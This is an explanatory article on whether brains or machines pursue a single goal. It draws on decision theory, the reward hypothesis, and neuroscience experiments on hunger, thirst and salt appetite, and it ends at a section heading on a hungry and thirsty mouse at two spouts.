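# Many innate drives or one objective function: how to judge whether a brain or a machine has a single goal

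## What would count as having a single objective function

Animals have innate drives, which are genetically specified tendencies to treat some conditions as good and others as bad. Hunger, thirst and fear are familiar examples, and humans also have many social drives. Several drives can be active at once, but the body can do only one thing next. A deer may be hungry, thirsty and afraid of a smell, and it will graze, walk to the stream or bolt. Does the deer have one goal, which it serves by choosing among these actions, or three goals that control its behavior at different times? That depends on what "having one goal" means, and the phrase can mean at least four different things.

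The question matters for artificial intelligence because people who argue about how advanced systems would behave often model them as maximising one utility function, roughly a single score for every outcome. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021, mainly by Katja Grace) summarises a common reason: an agent whose preferences do not fit that model can end up losing things it values, for instance through a "money pump", a chain of trades that each look acceptable. It concludes that this creates some pressure of unknown strength towards fitting the model, but does not show that advanced AI must fit it. The human brain is a useful test case because it is generally intelligent and seems to run on a bundle of drives. The brain is no counterexample to the model if those drives amount to one utility function, but otherwise anyone who applies the model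 to machines needs a separate argument for it.

### Reward, value and utility

"Objective function" can refer to any of three things, and a woman who likes cake is enough to show how they come apart.

A reward function is the rule that assigns a training signal to what happens to a learner. A hungry person gets a positive signal when sugar reaches her tongue, without having to learn it. The innate drive for sweet food is one component of the rule, but the rule doesn't assign a signal to cafés themselves.

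A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, an action or a plan. After the woman has eaten a few good slices of cake at the café on the corner, just seeing its awning raises her estimate. Estimates can be wrong. If the café hires a worse baker, the reward drops at the first bite, but her estimate of the value of walking there stays too high until she has eaten enough bad cake to correct it.

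A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. An observer infers these numbers from the agent's preferences and doesn't have to find them in the brain. Suppose the woman gives up sugar but still buys tea at the café because she wants the owner to stay in business. A utility function that fits her choices must assign a number to the café's survival, which is not part of the rule about sugar. Her loyalty may well have grown out of another innate drive, a social one, but a reward function that included this drive would still describe what trained her, whereas the utility function describes what she now chooses.

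Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, but decision theorists today usually mean only a measure of preference. In the modern sense, a person's utility function can rank her child's life above her own. Showing that an animal has a utility function therefore does not show that it seeks pleasure or any other single thing.

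### Expected utility and the four axioms

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory ranks actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that might follow from action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the case of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and a dry walk with free hands has 10.

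- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The utilities therefore have to represent how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

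Choices between gambles can show how far apart options are on an agent's scale of preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would do equally well for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, but Bangkok must stay three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Similarly, a rat that always takes sugar water over plain water, and plain water over quinine, has revealed only the order of its preferences. To measure the distances between them, an experimenter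 has to offer it risky options too.

All this assumes that the agent weighs gambles by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can describe an agent's preferences over gambles this way if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Violation: someone has no view at all on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.
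- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Violation: a buyer prefers car B to car A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Violation: someone refuses every gamble that risks death for a gain of $10, however small the risk.
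- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third option. Violation: someone refuses a 1% risk of getting nothing when the alternative is a sure $2,400, then accepts the same extra 1% for the same extra prize once both options will probably pay nothing.

This violation of independence is called the Allais paradox, after the French economist Maurice Allais, and many people who make that pair of choices see nothing wrong with it when someone points out the violation. The other axioms have critics too. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires an opinion on every pair of options, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking the remaining axioms. A good defence of continuity is that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 note.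 Whether a rational agent ought to obey the axioms is a separate question from whether a hungry, thirsty deer does obey them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life human choices.

### Four claims that "one objective" can mean

Someone who says the deer has one objective may mean that a single signal determines what it does at each moment, that a fixed rule computes this signal, that the deer's behaviour maximises the signal's total over time, or that its choices fit a utility function. Testing each claim requires different observations.

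**A single signal decides each moment.** Testing this requires tracing signals through the deer's nervous system to see whether they combine into one quantity that measures food, water and danger on a common scale before the animal acts. Seeing the deer do one thing at a time proves very little, because three circuits that each suppress the other two would also produce one behaviour at a time, without any such quantity.

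A brain can also have many training signals and still choose its actions by a single number, because a signal can train a prediction without selecting an action. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to a different compartment of a learning centre called the mushroom body, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. This is strong evidence against a single training signal, but it leaves open whether the fly picks its next action by one number. The essay mainly describes a model by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that combines many training signals with a single overall evaluation. In his model, a "steering subsystem", the mostly hardwired part of the brain that supplies innate drives, sends perhaps hundreds or thousands of different training signals to a "learning subsystem" that learns within a lifetime. Some of these signals train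 predictions of particular reactions, such as goosebumps or crying, and one concerns valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the current thought is good or bad.

**A fixed rule computes the signal.** The rule can stay the same for life even if its output changes from hour to hour. For example, a fixed rule that takes hunger as an input can assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

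Songbirds make a harder case. As Asterisk describes it, a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and dopamine neurons then respond to whether each note it sings is closer to that memory or further away. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A fixed reward function can account for the mate by including "mate present" as an input. The memory is harder to account for, because two birds with identical genes but different tutors would get different rewards for the same note. Reward is therefore not a fixed function of notes alone, though it may be a fixed function of notes and memories together. Anyone who claims that a brain has a fixed reward function has to specify its inputs. A fair test would be to hold the animal's bodily state and surroundings constant, vary only what it has learned, and see whether the reward signal changes. In Byrnes's model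 it often would, because hardwired circuits respond partly to learned predictions. The essay supports the model but calls it far from validated in its details.

**Behaviour maximises the signal's total over time.** A system can have one signal and a fixed rule and still not meet this condition. The woman who keeps walking to the café with the bad baker has a reward function but collects less reward than she could. To test for maximisation, an observer needs to know what the signal was and what the animal would have received had it acted otherwise. The second is usually much harder to find out.

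Computer scientists have a strong version of the claim, which Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis: everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what preferences must be like for this to be true. It starts from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility u. This is easy to turn into a reward for each step if the reward may depend on the entire past. The reward for a new step t after a history h is the utility that step adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). An animal would need a complete memory of its life to compute such a reward.

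Bowling and colleagues prove that, for a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, where γ is a discount on later rewards. Without discounting, the axiom says the following about an agent when a fair coin will decide which of two futures it gets and the same extra step must be added before one of them. The agent must not care which future it delays, even if it much prefers one to the other.

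An agent that wants to act differently in two successive situations violates the axiom, because the value of its second action depends on its first. An animal that wants a varied diet also violates it if its present state doesn't include a record of what it has eaten. Adding that record can fix the problem. Without it, a utility function may fit the animal's choices even though no step-by-step reward adds up to that function.

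**Choices fit a utility function.** An animal or machine with several drives can also behave in a sensible, stable way and still break the axioms. Suppose an animal gathers as much food as it can on average while keeping its average water balance at or above zero. The numbers below are invented.

| Where it spends the day | Food | Water balance |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 10 | −1 |
| Meadow | 4 | 0 |
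| Riverbank | 0 | +1 |

It picks the meadow over the ridge because the ridge breaks the water rule. Now suppose a coin toss sends it to the riverbank half the time, whichever it picks. Picking the ridge then averages 5 food and 0 water, while picking the meadow averages 2 food and +0.5 water. Both options now satisfy the water rule, so it picks the ridge because it gives more food. Adding the same possibility to both options has reversed its preference, which independence forbids. No utility function over these outcomes reproduces both choices. Bowling and colleagues use a problem of this form to show that goals with constraints can violate independence, and a similar problem to show that they can violate continuity.

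Experimenters can test this last claim by observing repeated choices, including choices between gambles, but only if they decide in advance what counts as an outcome. As AI Impacts points out, any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that exact history above every other.

A milder form of this redescription is legitimate. A rat that chooses water over food when thirsty and food over water when hungry is not being inconsistent, because "water while thirsty" and "water while hungry" are different options. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity on similar grounds. He argues that context should alter a preference only if it changes the option, in which case the description should include the change. The defence is sound, but without a limit on redescription, no choice could count as a violation of transitivity.

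Choices that seem to conflict with a single objective can also be explained as mistakes. Bowling and colleagues reply to the large psychological literature on human irrationality that a person's goals may satisfy every axiom even when her choices do not. That may be true of people and of deer, but it makes the claim of a single objective much harder to refute unless the experimenter has an independent estimate of how often the subject makes mistakes.

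If "prefers" just means "chooses", every animal satisfies completeness automatically, because it always does something. But a single choice can't show whether the animal had a preference. A deer that pauses and then walks to the stream may have compared water with food and preferred water, or it may have had no preference and gone that way because it had to go somewhere.

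## Tracing innate drives to the point where they meet

Anatomy bears most directly on the first of the four claims, that a single signal determines behaviour at each moment. A neuroscientist can pick a drive, find the cells that detect the underlying need, trace their connections towards the muscles, and look for a place where signals from different drives combine. Most of these routes begin in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates the body's internal state, or in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Researchers know in detail how several routes begin, but they know much less about the middle sections.

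### Hunger and thirst, from sensor to behaviour

Hunger is the best-studied case. The arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus contains a small population of AgRP neurons, named after a signalling molecule they release. An empty stomach secretes the hormone ghrelin, which excites these neurons. A full gut secretes peptide YY and fat cells secrete leptin, both of which inhibit them. AgRP neurons have leptin receptors, according to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, so they sense the body's fat stores directly. They become more active as a fast goes on.

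To show that these cells cause eating and don't just track the need for food, experimenters have to switch them on and off. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that mice search for food and eat intensely when researchers activate their AgRP neurons, but stop eating and can starve when researchers silence them. One of these neurons' connections runs to the parabrachial nucleus, a hindbrain area that handles taste and signals from the internal organs, which they normally inhibit. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* explains that destroying AgRP neurons in adult mice weakens this inhibition, and the mice starve to death.

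The sight or smell of food shuts AgRP neurons down within seconds, often before the first bite, and they stay quiet throughout the meal. Their firing rate is therefore a poor measure of hunger while a mouse is eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) briefly stimulated the neurons before any food was available, and the mice still ate intensely once it arrived, so the activity evidently produces a drive that outlasts it.

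The effect of destroying these neurons also depends on the mouse's age. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying them in newborns barely affects feeding, possibly because some of the neurons' connections have yet to form and other circuits can compensate. A brain that grows up without the adult circuit can therefore develop another way to make an energy deficit lead to eating.

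AgRP neurons promote eating, but Byrnes notes that they also project to brainstem areas that control pain tolerance and heat production. This makes sense because an animal close to starving should ignore a sore foot and save energy. These effects don't require comparing hunger with other drives. Only the part of the signal that reaches the motivation systems could contribute to a common measure of what to do next.

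Thirst begins in a similar way. The subfornical organ is a small structure in the middle of the brain where the blood-brain barrier is leaky, so its neurons can detect when the blood is too concentrated. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) as evidence that particular cells produce particular drives. Oka and colleagues used light to activate one population of neurons in the subfornical organ of mice that had already drunk all they wanted, and the mice immediately drank again. Activating a second population made thirsty mice drink far less. The extra drinking stopped when the light went off, whereas the effect of the hunger neurons lasted. If a later circuit compares hunger with thirst, it has to use signals with quite different timing.

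Researchers have followed the need for salt further, to cells that also respond to other rewards. When a rat with enough sodium tastes a salty solution, the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, drops below its resting level. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that after sodium depletion, the same taste produces larger peaks of activity than sugar does. The neurons' responses to salt and sugar could therefore share a common scale that reflects the body's needs, which makes these neurons a good candidate for a place where drives meet. But *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that sodium need also changes the response to salt in the hindbrain's taste areas and in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Need and taste may therefore be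 combined before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons.

### How many drives are there?

There is no agreed count of innate drives. Chen and Macosko list pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment among the innate aversions. They also cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity.

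The number of innate drives depends on how one counts them. The subfornical organ has one population of cells that triggers drinking and another that suppresses it, which could count as one drive or two. AgRP neurons are a single population, yet they influence eating, pain and body heat. Salt appetite might be a kind of hunger or a drive of its own. Counting bodily needs will give a different number from counting cell groups, and there is no reason to expect either to match the number of English words for feelings.

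Cell types are easier to count, but they aren't drives. Chen and Macosko review atlases of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, that sort neurons into thousands of types by their molecular make-up. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, all deep in the brain. Different parts of the cortex reuse largely the same cell types, whereas most small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have distinctive types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law:

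number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)^k

For the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, k is below 1, so a region with twice as many neurons has fewer than twice as many types. For the hypothalamus, pallidum and brainstem, the estimate of k is above 1, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons.

They explain the difference with Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem can grow by copying general-purpose circuits, because what a patch of cortex does depends mostly on its inputs and what it has learned, but the steering subsystem has to grow by adding new circuits, because each innate behaviour or drive poses its own problem. They conclude that the steering subsystem works as a "high-dimensional" biological reward function.

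The atlases are solid evidence that specialised cell types are concentrated in these deep regions. Linking those cell types to a reward function is an interpretation, which Chen and Macosko offer in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They credit Byrnes with the idea, so their preprint is not independent support for his view. Many jobs other than reward also need specialised cells. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which relies on a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing.

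"High-dimensional" also leaves open whether a rule produces one number or many. A rule can take thousands of inputs and produce one number, like the reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in the chess program that Chen and Macosko use as a comparison. It can also produce many numbers that no circuit ever adds together, and a census of cell types can't show which kind of rule a brain uses.

### Byrnes's decision loop

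Byrnes proposes that the brain takes in many signals but makes decisions using a single number. His model starts from the problem of how the two subsystems communicate. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, and he thinks its output early in life is essentially random. The genome can't connect a hunger circuit to the cortical neurons for "café", because those neurons can't be identified in advance.

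The steering subsystem has some senses of its own. For instance, the superior colliculus in the midbrain is what Asterisk calls a separate and mostly innate visual system. Innate circuits can make a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. But these circuits have no detector for a café, a debt or a plan to go to the gym, so they need some way to evaluate thoughts about these things. Byrnes proposes a four-step loop for doing this.

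1. **The cortex generates a thought.** The thought can include what the animal perceives, what it remembers and what it is about to do, such as "I'm going to eat that candy". The senses limit the options, since a person at a desk can't sincerely believe that she is scuba-diving.
2. **Learned predictors score the thought.** Each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste or valence itself. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, places them mainly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and guesses that in rodents the valence predictor alone takes up about a fifth of that territory.
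3. **Hardwired circuits combine the scores with bodily signals.** The hypothalamus and brainstem get the whole scorecard together with direct information about pain, hunger and so on. Their outputs include hormones, reflex movements, corrections that train the predictors, and a single valence for the thought.
4. **Valence keeps or discards the thought.** A thought with positive valence grows stronger and can control the muscles. One with negative valence fades, and the cortex generates another.

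Choosing between two plans therefore often means thinking of them in turn. Byrnes imagines a fish that is swimming to its cave when it passes a path to the reef. The thought of going to the reef briefly replaces the thought of the cave. If the new thought has a higher valence, the fish turns. If it has a lower one, the thought of the cave returns and the fish swims on. Johnson and Redish (2007) found that when rats were at a fork in a maze, neurons in their hippocampus represented one route and then the other. This supports the idea that animals consider options one after another, but not the further idea that a single valence signal decides between them.

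Step 3 allows two ways of setting the valence. In "defer" mode, the steering subsystem passes on the learned guess unchanged. In "override" mode, it replaces the guess with a value that its own circuits compute from the other scores and the state of the body. Byrnes suspects that real brains can mix the two. One simple way to write that is:

actual valence = (1 − w) × learned guess + w × hardwired value

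where w = 0 is pure deferring and w = 1 is pure overriding. Most everyday plans would have a low w, because the hardwired circuits have no information about cover letters or bus timetables except what the predictors supply.

Neuroscientists broadly accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for needs such as hunger, and that animals learn to predict rewards and bodily reactions. The scorecard, the single valence and the switch between deferring and overriding are Byrnes's hypotheses, and he says the model is his own view, not a consensus in the field.

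### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that the same is true of cues the animal has learned to associate with a reward. The hard question is whether a new bodily state can change a cue's appeal immediately, before the animal has had a chance to learn what the cue is worth in that state.

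Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested this with rats and three metal levers. Each time the first lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, roughly three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by sugar solution and the third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

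After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. They then presented the levers without any salt or sugar, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. When they were given the salt solution again later that day, they licked as rats do when they like a taste. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

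Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes how attractive a cue is at each encounter, using what the animal has learned and the body's current state. The experiment strongly supports this. The rats' past experiences with the lever had all been disgusting, so if they had relied only on a stored average of those experiences, they would have stayed away from it.

Byrnes treats the result as a clear case of overriding. The valence predictor had learned that the lever meant something bad, while another predictor had learned that it meant salt. When the body is short of salt, innate circuits respond to a prediction of salt with a strongly positive valence, regardless of the valence predictor's output. The data fit this account but don't require it, and Byrnes offers an alternative without an override. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times, and their ordinary feed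 was probably slightly salty, so the valence predictor could have learned that salt is good when the body is low on it and generalized to a much stronger solution. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

The experiment doesn't identify a single location either. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of the salt lever and a need for salt raised Fos in the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum), the ventral pallidum, parts of the prefrontal cortex and the ventral tegmental area. Fos shows that these areas were active, but not which of them caused the rats' behavior to change.

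### Layers and separate controllers

Some researchers doubt that drives meet at a single point. Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation*, write that how the mammalian brain resolves conflicts between drives "remains mysterious". They argue that local circuits resolve these conflicts together with mechanisms spread across many levels of the nervous system, from brainstem to forebrain.

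In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) ask whether an animal's goals are single scalar functions, or single numbers that its behaviour optimises, and answer that goals emerge from several interacting systems. In their model, the lowest layer has a separate behaviour system for each basic need, such as security or exploration, and a controller that shifts priorities among them as needs and dangers change. A middle layer learns which cues matter. A top layer stores sequences of actions that led to a goal, and becomes active when signals from the lower layers are too weak to trigger anything.

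Verschure and colleagues disagree with Byrnes less than it first appears. The lowest layer of their model ends in a strict winner-take-all choice where the drives meet, though such a choice can be made without computing one overall value for each plan. Byrnes allows some behaviour to bypass valence, the single number that is supposed to control voluntary action and attention. In his account, the mouse's circuit for running from birds works without any help from the learning subsystem.

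An experiment could separate the two views by disrupting the proposed valence signal while an animal chooses between food, water and safety. If one signal determines all these choices, the disruption should impair all of them. If different layers resolve different conflicts, some choices should be unaffected. Sodium need causes changes from the hindbrain to the striatum, which fits the layered view well. But this doesn't refute Byrnes, because many areas could adjust a signal that still ends in one valence.

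In a third account, the drives stay separate until an action is chosen. "The Mind in the Wheel", a 14-part series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, models the mind as a set of feedback controllers, like thermostats. Each controller compares something such as body temperature with a set point, produces an error signal and votes for actions that would reduce the error. Byrnes agrees that innate drives exist and that feedback matters, but he objects to the rest. AgRP neurons respond to several hormones and have several effects, and he finds nothing in them that quite matches a set point or a device that compares it with the current level.

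Byrnes's best objection is about foresight. A person with an empty bladder may decline a glass of water so as not to need a toilet later, yet a bladder controller should have no error to correct at that point, and so nothing to vote on. Byrnes adds that people learn many things, such as how to spell, that don't belong to any one controller. He admits that he may have misunderstood how the proposed controllers handle the bladder case. A defender could let each controller vote on predicted errors as well as present ones, which would explain why the person declines the water. The objection therefore shows that predictions have to influence the choice, but not that they have to merge into a single valence first.

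### How drives become specific wants

An innate hunger drive makes eating rewarding when energy is low, but it includes no knowledge of restaurants. People learn about restaurants from experience, and what people and animals learn depends heavily on which innate rewards they start with. In Asterisk's example, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

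In Byrnes's model, learning passes value backwards from a result to the steps before it. At first, a man walks to a shelf because he is thinking of the candy there. After enough repetitions, the thought of walking to the shelf has positive valence by itself, and he may find himself there without remembering why. Similarly, overtrained rats in an experiment by Adams (1982) kept responding for a reward after it had lost its value to them.

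This learning can leave surprising gaps. Dickinson and Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the test strongly preferred the lever. Byrnes infers that all the rats had the necessary information in their brains. Innate circuits made drinking good during thirst, and the cortex predicted that the lever would bring a drink. But nothing connected the two until the rats had tried the drink while thirsty.

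In a related study, Balleine (1992) found that rats seemed to value food differently at two steps of one short plan. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but then did not open the flap to the food. Byrnes argues that predictions of valence reach across long chains of action, while predictions of bodily reactions, which the hardwired circuits can check against the body's needs, mostly fade after a few seconds or steps. On this account, the value learned while hungry dominated at the lever, and fullness took over only near the food. Dickinson had a comparable experience on holiday in Sicily, where he was sick after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes says he had oversimplified, since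 some bodily predictions in humans seem to reach further ahead than a few seconds or steps.

These cases mean that an adult's drives don't compete with fixed strengths. Arbitration between them depends partly on a learned estimate of what each plan will bring. Two equally thirsty rats with the same genes and the same lever in front of them can act differently because only one has drunk sugar water while thirsty.

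Byrnes goes further and claims that every human want ultimately comes from innate drives. In his view, a hunger striker wants to eat because of one drive and wants freedom because of others, probably social ones. His main argument is that any explanation of why she cares about freedom has to end in something that simply feels good or bad. Even if he is right about where her wish for freedom came from, it may no longer depend on the drives that started it, just as the café customer's loyalty to the owner isn't a desire for social reward.

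### What anatomy can and cannot settle

Current evidence suggests but does not establish that a single signal decides what an animal does at each moment. Some dopamine neurons respond to both salt and sugar and adjust to the body's needs, as we would expect if drives shared a scale. But these neurons may be training predictions, as in the fruit fly, instead of selecting the next action. To establish the claim, experimenters would have to find a signal that combines several drives before the animal acts, change it directly, and show that the animal's choice changes as predicted.

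Anatomy can also help test the claim that a fixed rule computes the signal, because it can reveal the rule's inputs. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the relative strengths of innate drives, and a fixed rule could include all of these slowly changing factors as inputs. Learned predictions are harder to accommodate. If the hardwired circuits mostly follow a learned prediction, they may be the same in every rat even though most of what determines a plan's valence differs between rats.

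We can learn very little from wiring about whether behaviour maximises the signal over time. The full rats that pressed a lever for food and then didn't eat it don't seem to be maximising the signal, and it took a behavioural experiment to show this.

Anatomy also cannot show whether choices fit a utility function. A brain whose drives never meet in one place could still make consistent choices if evolution and learning had tuned its separate circuits to one another. Choices could be inconsistent even if a single valence determined them all. For example, if an animal's valence for going to the stream depends on whether it has just thought about food or about a predator, its preference between the stream and the meadow could reverse with the order of those thoughts.

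## Observing what animals do when drives conflict

An animal with only one pressing need reveals little about arbitration, the process that determines which of several active drives controls behaviour at a given moment. A thirsty mouse will drink whether its brain compares thirst with every other drive or just runs the only active circuit. Experimenters therefore create two needs at once and make the animal choose which one to satisfy. They also vary each need separately, for instance by withholding food but not water, to test whether behaviour depends on one need or on the balance between the two.

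The oldest version of this experiment is imaginary. Aristotle asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water at equal distances, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues, in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), turned the puzzle into a laboratory test with mice. They compared three simple rules that the mice might follow:

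- Fixed priority: the mouse serves one need until it is satisfied and then turns to the other, so a session contains a single switch.
- Serving the larger need: the mouse works on whichever need is greater until the two are level. It then alternates regularly, with a lag because food and water take time to affect the body.
- Random choice: the mouse picks without regard to its needs or its last choice. If the odds are even, it takes the same reward about twice in a row on average.

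### Does hunger come first?

*Hunger-driven motivational state competition* (Burnett, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested hunger against thirst, anxiety, innate fear and social contact in mice. Hunger could suppress all of these, but often only when the mice could get at food. These results seem to support a fixed priority with hunger at the top, but a ranking of needs can't by itself explain why access to food mattered, because a mouse is still hungry when food is out of reach.

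In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) made hunger compete with sex. They tested male mice in five states: fed, fasted for 18 hours, fasted for 48 hours, and two in which fed mice were made artificially hungry by light that activated their AgRP neurons, either during the test or for 20 minutes beforehand. In the test, a female in heat spent 20 minutes in the male's cage, sometimes with food there and sometimes without.

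When food was present, the hungrier the males were, the less time they spent mating. When there was no food, they spent about the same amount of time mating in all five states. Males in every state also ate less when a female was present. Hunger evidently made the males choose food over mating when both were available, rather than making them less interested in mating itself. We would expect this if their brains compared the available options, but a feeding circuit that suppresses the mating circuit only when the mouse detects food would produce the same result without any comparison.

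Real and artificial hunger had different effects. Burnett and colleagues recorded how often each male mouse went from one behaviour to another, such as from pursuing the female to mounting her. With food present, every kind of hunger changed these sequences, but using light to activate AgRP neurons during the test changed them most. Unlike natural hunger, the light kept these neurons active even after food appeared. In females, by contrast, a 48-hour fast reduced receptiveness to males, but artificial hunger did not. A long fast also lowers blood sugar and insulin, raises a stress hormone and shrinks muscle and fat. Activating AgRP neurons therefore varies one hunger signal precisely, but doesn't reproduce the other effects of a fast.

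Whether hunger outranks fear or pain also depends on how strong the hunger is and what kind of pain the animal feels. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes unpublished work by Nicholas Betley's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, in which mice that smelled a predator put food first only when researchers activated enough of their hunger neurons. The number needed differed from mouse to mouse. In earlier work from the same laboratory, hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw, which makes sense because an animal with an injury that takes months to heal still has to leave its nest to eat. But they reacted as usual to brief heat or pressure, and acute pain reduced the activity of their hunger neurons.

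*Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* (2025) reports similar flexibility in male flies that had to divide their time between cleaning off dust, eating and courting females. The flies alternated between these actions, and genetically similar flies in the same conditions made different choices. The study proposes that they alternate because each action satisfies one of several competing drives, but allows that the drives may simply fade at different rates.

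Drives can change each other's effects as well as compete. Virgin female mice usually ignore pups or care for them. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) reports that a few hours without food made more of them attack pups, and that the effect of hunger combined with that of the reproductive cycle. If hunger only competed with parental care for control of the body, a hungry female should leave the pups to look for food. A model that only adds up separate scores for "food" and "pups" would miss the interaction between the two states, which it needs to predict an attack.

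No one has found a single place where the brain resolves all these conflicts. The Transmitter reports that Betley's group has not found one for hunger and fear, and Burnett and colleagues, in their reply to the reviewers of *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, doubt that one exists for choices such as that between food and sex. The lateral hypothalamus is a plausible candidate because it receives metabolic, emotional, sensory and social signals. But the review *Balancing acts* (2026) notes that researchers know far less about how the circuits for feeding, anxiety and social behaviour work together than about each one alone.

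Dopamine neurons, already a candidate because of how they respond to salt, are sensitive to other needs too. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), mice learned that one tone meant food and another meant water. When the researchers then restricted only food or only water, the neurons' responses to the tones depended on which one the mice lacked. In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026), Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues report that AgRP neurons amplify the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards.

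These results also suggest a common scale, but they are hard to reconcile with the mating experiment. If a smaller dopamine response made a reward less attractive, hungry males should have mated less even without food. Perhaps the suppression doesn't extend to mating, or perhaps these responses mainly control eating once the animal has found food. Bacharach and colleagues found that dopamine signalling during encounters with food was necessary for the hunger-driven eating that followed, which fits the second explanation. Experimenters could test these explanations by measuring the dopamine response to a female in hungry males with and without food in the cage.

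### A hungry and thirsty mouse at two spouts

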